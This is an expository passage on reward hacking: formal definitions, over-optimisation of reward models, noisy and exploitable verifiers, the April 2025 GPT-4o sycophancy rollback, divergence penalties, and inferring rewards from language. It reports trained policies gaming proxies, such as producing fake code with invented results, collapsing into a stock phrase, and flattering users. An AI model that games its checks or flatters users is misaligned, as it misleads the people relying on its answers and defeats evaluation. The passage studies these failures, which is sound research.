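One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room, because a plan with a higher proxy score is then never worth less to the owner than a plan with a lower one.

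This proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning only the attic, every day, scores 1 a day on the proxy and is worth 1. Cleaning the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a policy can mix behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The reason is that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. When two rewards use different weights, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

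Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost every realistic proxy fails this test. They instead define proxies and reward hacking relative to a reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. This excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

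In a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars influence the flow, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journeys as long as everybody drives normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

A high correlation can hide such a failure. Suppose, for example, that the household robot's proxy is the amount of dust it picks up each hour.

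| What the robot does in an hour | Share of hours under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans one room | 33.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans two rooms | 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Tips out its bin and sweeps up the dust again | 0.1% | 5 | −3 |

The behaviour in the last row is so rare that the correlation is 0.95. The reference policy earns a true reward of about 1 an hour, but the policy that maximises the proxy tips out the bin every hour and earns −3. This is reward hacking under both definitions. The definitions would give different results if sweeping up the same dust left the floor a little cleaner and had a true reward of 1.5. The proxy would still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because cleaning two rooms has a higher true reward but a lower proxy reward. There would be no hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition,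 because 1.5 is higher than the reference policy's average.

The second definition is more useful for deciding whether to release a system, since the alternative is usually the system already in use. But its result depends on the choice of reference policy, and nobody can calculate the correlation exactly without knowing the true reward.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model fitted to comparisons is a proxy in this sense. It may predict people's choices well for answers like those in its training data, but a policy trained against it moves towards other answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of such training, using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models, then scored the policies trained against those proxies.

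They measured how far training had moved a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the starting policy to give an answer, averaged over the new policy's answers. If the robot tips out its bin every hour instead of once in a thousand hours, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9.

The gold score first rose with this distance and then fell. For reinforcement learning, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve followed

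gain in gold score = d × (u − v × log d),

where u and v depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain is largest at d = exp(u ÷ v − 1). With the invented values u = 1 and v = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 and is back to zero when the divergence reaches 148. Larger policies gained less from this training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance.

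Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. The same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop this rate from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

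#### How much data supports how much training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Leaving out a factor for how many answers are relevant to each prompt, a policy at KL divergence K, trained on M comparisons, can improve on the reference policy by at most

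σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M)).

Both limits arise because the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ × √(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others, so no method can do better than picking the best of those 2M. Likewise, a policy that always gives the best of N answers from the reference policy has moved a distance of roughly log N from the reference policy.

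Collecting more data therefore helps only a little. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41%. The useful training distance increases by only 6.9. Training beyond the useful distance exploits errors in the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than straight-line or square-root growth in M. It also held when they added random errors to the labels.

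These experiments probably understate the problem, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. The curves therefore show the harm from limited data and small reward models but not from biased raters. Laidlaw and colleagues, who also used a large reward model as the true reward, found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

### What a verifier's error rates do

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual training method samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

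Let p be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and q the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. If these errors are random, a right answer gets an average mark of 1 − q and a wrong answer gets p. The difference is

J = 1 − p − q.

If a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability p = 0.1 and rejects a right one with probability q = 0.2, right answers get an average mark of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss. Training depends on J because subtracting the group's average mark removes any amount common to right and wrong answers.

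Many methods also divide by the standard deviation of the marks. If half the answers are right, the marks average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.497, and the difference becomes 0.7 ÷ 0.497 = 1.41. A perfect verifier would give 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the signal is still about 70% as strong as with a perfect verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to predict the course of training. Write x for the share of wrong answers and s for the standard deviation of the marks. In the simplest version of their model, x changes at a rate proportional to

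−(J ÷ s) × x² × (1 − x)².

If J is positive, x falls towards zero, and noise in the verifier slows learning without changing that limit. If J is zero, x has no trend, and if J is negative, x rises towards one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the marks. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

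| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

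False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, and the formula may explain this. When a model gets only 12.8% of answers right, a 70% false-positive rate means that most of the many wrong answers are marked right, and J ÷ s is 0.68. A 70% false-negative rate affects only the few right answers, and J ÷ s is 1.56. By the same formula, false negatives should do more harm once most answers are right.

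Training often penalises distance from a reference policy, which also changes the prediction. The policy then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Noise makes J smaller, which weakens the effect of the reward, so the final accuracy is lower however long training continues.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

The formula for J assumes that p and q stay fixed. Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and two verifiers each accept every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, so both have J = 0.99. The first makes its errors at random. The second accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of both right and wrong answers.

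With the first verifier, no feature of a wrong answer makes acceptance more likely, so a policy can't learn to cause the verifier's error. With the second, an answer containing the phrase always gets a mark of 1, while other answers average 0.2, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero. All the answers in a group then get the same mark, so the policy stops learning. The policy doesn't have to understand the verifier for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever features go with high marks.

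Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous than systematic false positives. If a verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the policy can get more reward by switching to another format, but its answers still have to be correct.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested these ideas on sums with decimals, where a program can always check the true answer. They trained two small models with verifiers that had deliberate faults:

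| Fault in the verifier | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing a word associated with computer code | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

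The last two faults differ only in which word is rewarded. Answers that began with the polite word still contained proper working, but answers with the other word contained imitation code and an invented result, so rewarding that word taught the model to stop doing arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for the polite word and 0.6% for the other, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

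Egashira and colleagues predicted the outcome from how often the triggering feature appears before training and how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are. Common features of bad answers caused collapse. Rare features of bad answers tended to die out, because correct answers without them earned rewards too. Rare features of good answers could spread along with the correct answers and then halt progress.

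The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training went. A verifier that accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both. But training with it went worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Similar failures occur when a language model judges the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94% of outputs became the same stock phrase, and another experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In both cases the judge had a weakness that the policy could find by ordinary trial and error.

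### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the marks for a whole group of answers. With the marks reversed for up to 20% of groups, the average score on the validation problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct marks. At 30% the loss was 2 points, and above 30% performance dropped substantially. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

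Other work sounds much more pessimistic. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhu and Kang, who call noisy data "destructive" to this kind of training in their title, and El Mansouri and colleagues, who found in experiments that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

These results mostly concern different kinds of error. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses its training signal. If that happens to 20% of groups at random, the average signal still points the right way, at 60% of its original strength. Zhu and Kang instead replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. A policy can't carry such an error over to other questions, but the error recurs whenever its question does, so it doesn't average out. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

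Training conditions explain some of the remaining conflict. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time and penalised distance from a reference policy, and random errors should lower the final result under those conditions. They also left out a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Plesner and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their paper's title. Reversing the marks of individual answers instead of groups, at a rate of only 10%, lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. When a model judged the programs in place of tests, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of error rate, error type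 and chance. A verifier that makes random errors can evidently be good enough, but this gives little reassurance about one that consistently makes the same mistakes.

The effect of incorrect marks also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model trained with the marks for 40% of questions reversed still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct marks. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

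Another experiment raises doubts about such benchmark gains. A mathematics version of Qwen gained 21.4 points on that benchmark from random marks, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The model could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their opening parts, so one possible reason is that it had seen the benchmark in earlier training. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the field's estimates of how much noise training can tolerate may be too high for other models.

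### Exact checking and its limits

Mathematics and programming are the most suitable subjects for training on a proxy. A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against tests, or check every step of a formal proof. These checks use few resources, need no human labels, and do not depend on how persuasive an answer sounds.

Answer checkers also tend to make the less harmful kind of error, which is rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a mathematical answer, but on average recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On a standard set of problems, one such checker had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 10.4%, giving a J of 0.90. A language model judging the same problems had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, giving a J of 0.50.

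However, these checkers measure only part of what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a checker that looks only at final answers gives a sound derivation the same score as a correct guess with invented reasoning. Code tests cover only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tasks sampled from a widely used software benchmark. For 28.5% of those tasks, repeated attempts produced a wrong program that passed the tests.

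A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect verifier, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. But it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody still has to write a statement that expresses what they meant. For example, if a developer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the statement.

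Gupta and Joshi report that such mistakes are common. An audit of five formal-mathematics benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved by machine. They included statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. In another project, a program translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Even with exact checking, people still have to write down what they want, although one formal statement is much easier to inspect than a million marks.

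### Approval as a reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

Clicks and ratings are not exact in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added users' approval to the rewards for GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

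OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

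Before release, the new version's scores on OpenAI's test sets were fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

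The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because it relied partly on the same evidence. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between answers, and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. The expert testers, who used a different kind of judgement, were the ones who noticed something.

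This looks like reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the previous version as the reference policy, since OpenAI judged the update worse and withdrew it. The approval signal's contribution to the harm is less certain, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without that signal.

### Staying near a reference policy

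If a proxy is reliable for ordinary behaviour, one defence is to keep the policy close to that behaviour. Developers of language models usually subtract from the proxy reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given distance but no measurable gain in the gold score. In their experiments, it worked no better than stopping training at the same distance.

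Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes. The first is to measure how far the policy has moved by the situations it reaches as well as the actions it chooses. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, giving slightly less at each dose barely changes each action but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, measuring actions alone gives the same result as measuring both.

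The second is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence (χ²). To calculate it, each behaviour's frequency under the new policy is divided by its frequency under the reference policy. This ratio is averaged over the new policy's behaviour, and one is subtracted from the average. In the dust example, always cleaning two rooms has a χ² of 2 and always tipping out the bin has a χ² of 999. The KL divergences are 1.1 and 6.9, so a KL penalty distinguishes much less sharply between a common behaviour and a very rare one.

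The χ² divergence also provides a guarantee. Write ρ for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

If training makes the right-hand side positive, the true reward has improved, even though nobody has observed that reward. This guarantee requires that ρ is known and that the policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does.

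Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. The first two columns are in thousands, and higher numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin dosing | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
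| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Each of these penalties prevented most of the damage. The advantage of χ² was large for insulin dosing and small for the chatbot, where a KL penalty already worked. But the table shows each penalty at its best strength, selected using the true reward, which a real designer could not observe. The recommended method also worked over a wider range of strengths, which is somewhat reassuring.

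### Optimising against a set of plausible rewards

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. Inverse reward design can also lead to worst-case planning, but it infers the candidate reward functions from the setting where the designer tested the proxy.

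Liu and colleagues found a formula for the worst case, so the method doesn't have to search through the candidates. In the same units as before,

gain in true reward ≥ ρ × gain in proxy reward − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²).

Applied to the dust example, where ρ is 0.95, the two guarantees are:

| Policy | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Minimum from Laidlaw and colleagues | Minimum from Liu and colleagues |
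|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cleans two rooms | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Always tips out its bin | 4.84 | −4.84 | −4.96 | −4.84 |

Either minimum would lead the robot to clean rooms. The second minimum is closer to the truth, and it is exact for the tipping policy because the true reward here happens to be the worst one that the correlation allows.

In five simulated environments, the worst-case method achieved higher worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It directly maximises worst-case reward, so its higher and steadier average rewards over a large range of correlations are more informative. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The worst case is then a short list of weights that people can read to see which flaw in the proxy would do the most harm.

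Both methods require the designer to estimate ρ, and if the estimate is too high, they rely too heavily on the proxy reward. Like worst-case planning in inverse reward design, they also discourage unfamiliar behaviour that would be useful.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical reason to accept this drawback. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem assumes that nobody corrects the proxy. Most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and developers could usually fix them, as OpenAI did within days, but a fix depends on somebody noticing the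 problem in time.

Developers can also correct a proxy during training, for example with people's comparisons, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Egashira and colleagues tried replacing a faulty verifier with a perfect one for some of the training steps. Doing this for one step in ten was enough to turn most early plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse took one step in two. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty verifier, but it also learned to give correct answers, because the perfect verifier rewarded only those.

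## Instructions and descriptions as evidence about a reward

People can also tell a machine what they want, either with an instruction, such as "Keep off the paint," or with a description, such as "Wet paint marks easily." An instruction supplies part of a policy because it specifies what to do in some situations. A description supplies part of the reward function, and the machine has to work out what to do from it. The written criteria that developers use to score a chatbot's answers are mostly descriptions.

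People who choose their own words praise and criticise as well as instruct and describe. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, commented after each round. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Instructions were probably rare because the best path was harder to put into words than the best shapes. The learner has to link each kind of comment to something different. "Good job" applies to everything the robot has just collected, so the learner can't tell which shape earned the praise. An instruction applies to what the robot should have collected, and a description names the relevant shape or colour.

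### Literal and pragmatic reading

A literal listener takes the words at face value, while a pragmatic listener also considers what the speaker could have said instead. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot, "Do not go into the water." A robot that never moves has obeyed the literal instruction, but a pragmatic robot would infer that the speaker doesn't want it to stay still, because a speaker who wanted that would have said so.

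The rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012, turns this reasoning into three steps. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with Alice, who tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies." Suppose there were three cookies, and Bob knows that Alice ate at least one but thinks she is equally likely to have eaten one, two or three.

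The model starts with a literal listener, who rules out every possibility that would make the words false. "Some" is true of one, two or three cookies, so this listener gives each number a probability of 1/3. If the word were "all", only three cookies would remain possible.

Next comes a speaker, who tends to choose the words that are most useful to the literal listener:

P(words | facts) ∝ exp(β × usefulness).

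Usefulness here is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth. If Alice ate all three cookies, that probability is 1 after "all" and 1/3 after "some". With β = 1, the speaker therefore says "all" three times in four and "some" one time in four. If Alice ate one or two, only "some" is true.

Finally, a pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. After hearing "some", Bob's belief that Alice ate all three is

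(1/4) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1/4) = 1/9,

down from 1/3. With β = 3 it would be 1/57. Bob has inferred "some but not all" from the fact that Alice didn't say "all". The speaker's rule is the choice formula with sentences as the options, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their treatment of language is equivalent to this model.

Such inferences are less secure than the literal meaning, because Alice could add "in fact, all of them" without contradicting herself. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) also explains that the inference depends on the question under discussion. If Bob had asked whether Alice had eaten any, "some" would not suggest that she had left any. A pragmatic listener therefore has to know the speaker's goal.

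### What a helpful guide should say

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues adapted the model to a speaker who wants the listener to act well. In their example, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three textures. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or solid doesn't change the value. Each patch contains three kinds, and the tourist picks one mushroom from each patch. The guide sees the first patch but not the later ones, and can make only one remark.

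An instruction names a kind of mushroom, and a literal tourist takes that kind if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one colour or texture. The tourist then picks by the usual exponential rule, with β = 3, treating any colour or texture the guide didn't mention as worth zero on average.

If the tourist will visit H patches, the usefulness of a remark is

(1 ÷ H) × present reward + (1 − 1 ÷ H) × future reward.

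Present reward is what the tourist can expect from the patch in view, and future reward is the average over all 84 possible patches. Suppose the patch in view contains a spotted red, a solid red and a solid blue mushroom. The definitions then give these values:

| Remark | Present reward | Future reward | Average over 2 patches | Average over 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
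| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is best for a tourist who will visit only this patch, because it unambiguously identifies the best mushroom there. But spotted red mushrooms grow in only a third of patches, and in the others the tourist has to guess. For two or three patches, the best remark is a warning against blue mushrooms. For four or more, it is a remark about green mushrooms, because 76% of patches contain one, although this patch has none.

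Instructions are therefore better for a listener who acts once under supervision, and descriptions for one who will act alone for a long time. The advantage of instructions also grows with the number of options the listener can see, because one fact about colour or texture is then less likely to identify the best one.

### Inferring the reward from the guide's words

A pragmatic tourist infers which mushroom values would have made this remark a good choice. As in inverse reward design, the tourist treats what the person supplied as chosen to work in a particular setting. "Take the spotted red one" then suggests that spotted red is worth more than the other two kinds in view, which may help in patches that have no spotted red mushrooms.

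How far the tourist should generalise from a remark depends on how many patches the guide had in mind. If the tourist assumes too many, they will read too much into a remark meant only for the first patch. The tourist can infer the number from the type of remark, because an instruction suggests the guide was thinking of the patch in view and a description suggests the guide was thinking further ahead.

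Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists and so produced 2,772 remarks. Participants saw whether a tourist would visit one, two or four patches, then picked an instruction or a description from menus. They never saw what the tourist did. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions for one patch and descriptions for more. The researchers then gave the remarks to simulated tourists who read them in different ways. In a further test, the tourists also learned from the mushrooms they picked:

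| How the tourist reads the remark | Future reward | Reward lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No remark | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatically, assuming one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatically, assuming four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatically, knowing the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatically, inferring the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The whole benefit of pragmatic reading came from instructions. For a tourist who inferred the number of patches, pragmatic reading raised future reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. A literal tourist treats an instruction only as an order. This can do harm later, since 57% of the instructions named a kind of mushroom that wasn't the best, and a literal tourist kept taking the named kind after learning that another was probably better.

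Reading descriptions pragmatically worked less well than reading them literally because the model of the guide was wrong. The modeled guide cares only about the tourist's rewards and will say something false if it helps. A pragmatic tourist who hears that spotted is worth +1 therefore still thinks it may be worth +2. Real participants almost always gave the true value, so the tourist would have done better to believe them. I calculate from the two averages that a tourist who read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have gained about another 0.04.

 

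That remedy depends on people staying truthful, which was easy in the experiment because the menus contained exact values and both sides knew what every word referred to.

### Booking flights in ordinary language

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) let people use their own words in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. One player had preferences over eight features of flights, such as price, airline and number of stops. In each round, both players saw three new flights. In the first round, the player with the preferences described the flight they wanted. In later rounds, the other player could either pick a flight immediately or ask for another description, and a wrong pick also led to a new description. Both players earned points for correct picks, with more for picks made without asking, and lost points for wrong ones. The 813 games produced 2,568 remarks.

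Suppose a user says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," and that flight happens to be expensive. The choice alone might suggest a taste for expensive flights, but the words suggest that the airline is what matters. Lin and colleagues therefore modelled the speaker as a mixture:

P(words) = α × P(words that pick out the best flight here) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe the preferences).

They set α to 0.5 and tested how often the inferred preferences led to the right choice among three new flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

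| What the learner uses | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the words point to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only what the words say about preferences (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |

For comparison, a learner that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2%. The test used the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary conversations.

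What people said about their preferences helped most in the early rounds, because they tended to mention the features they cared about most. Later they repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight still provided evidence about all eight features. Choosing the better of the two single-source readings for each round, with hindsight, would have reached 62.9%, higher than the mixture did. But it is often unclear which reading is right. Someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may only be naming the airline to identify the flight.

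### Speaking of things nobody has seen

Unlike the other sources of evidence, language can tell a learner about things that aren't present, which is why the remark about green mushrooms was useful. However many labels and proxies the household robot gets from a house without wet paint, its belief in b = 4 stays at 0.5. But its owner can say "Wet paint marks easily" before any paint arrives. This matters most for hazards, such as poisonous mushrooms, that a learner shouldn't discover by trying them.

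A teacher can also state in words a rule that examples only suggest. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had 208 pairs teach each other which shapes earned points, either by chatting or by playing a round while the learner watched. Both methods worked when a single feature determined a shape's value. Chatting worked better for more complicated rules, such as one that rewarded filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones. Learners who only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

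### Vagueness and omission

Ordinary descriptions rarely contain numbers. "Wet paint marks easily" suggests that b is above zero, but a robot deciding whether to spend two extra minutes on a detour needs to know whether b is above 2. Words for degrees also lack sharp boundaries, and *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* models expressions of probability as true to varying degrees.

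Instructions can be unclear about which object they refer to. *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot told to pick up the knife from a counter with two knives on it. The instruction fits two tasks with different rewards. Repeating it doesn't show which task the person means, but watching what the person does might. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses a person's demonstrations to clarify ambiguous instructions. It also uses the instruction to decide which parts of the situation matter, and the reward model learns to ignore the others.

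But people leave out things that matter. They may forget them, think them too obvious to mention or not know that they are there. A pragmatic listener is especially exposed to this error, because it treats silence as evidence. Suppose the household robot can avoid the paint by crossing the rug, which takes 5 minutes, or avoid both in 7 minutes. Its owner says, "Keep off the paint." If she could equally have said, "Keep off the paint and the rug," the robot compares the two:

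| | Reward of the 5-minute route | Reward of the 7-minute route | Chance that she mentions only the paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| She minds about the rug (a = 4) | −9 | −7 | 0.119 |
| She doesn't mind (a = 0) | −5 | −7 | 0.881 |

The robot's belief that a = 4 falls from 0.5 to 0.119. That is reasonable if she considered the rug and chose not to mention it, but wrong if she forgot it. The robot has made the same mistake as the robot in the peanut example, which assumed that the shopper had seen every packet on the shelf. A literal robot would have stayed at 0.5.

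### Exaggeration

*Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* notes that the rational speech acts model normally assumes speakers say only what is literally true. A speaker who cares about what the listener does next has a reason to say something false. In the mushroom patch above, saying that spotted is worth +2 instead of +1 raises the present reward from 0.82 to 0.99, because it makes the tourist less likely to pick one of the other mushrooms by mistake.

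Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated the consequences in a similar game. Speakers who aimed only to make the listener choose the best option in view told the truth 33% of the time. Their listeners earned 1.18 on average in that situation, compared with 0.54 for listeners whose speaker picked true statements at random. In other situations, listeners earned less from the exaggerated statements (0.49) than from the true ones (0.54). Speakers were more truthful when they took more of the listener's possible actions into account.

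The participants in the mushroom experiment hardly exaggerated, even when the tourist would visit only one patch. This is encouraging, but they chose values from a menu after a quiz on the correct ones, and people shouting at a robot to stop may be less exact. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues model a speaker who weighs both the accuracy of the listener's beliefs and the results of the listener's actions. A learner with this model could trust a stated value more without assuming that it is always exact.

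### Words attached to the wrong thing

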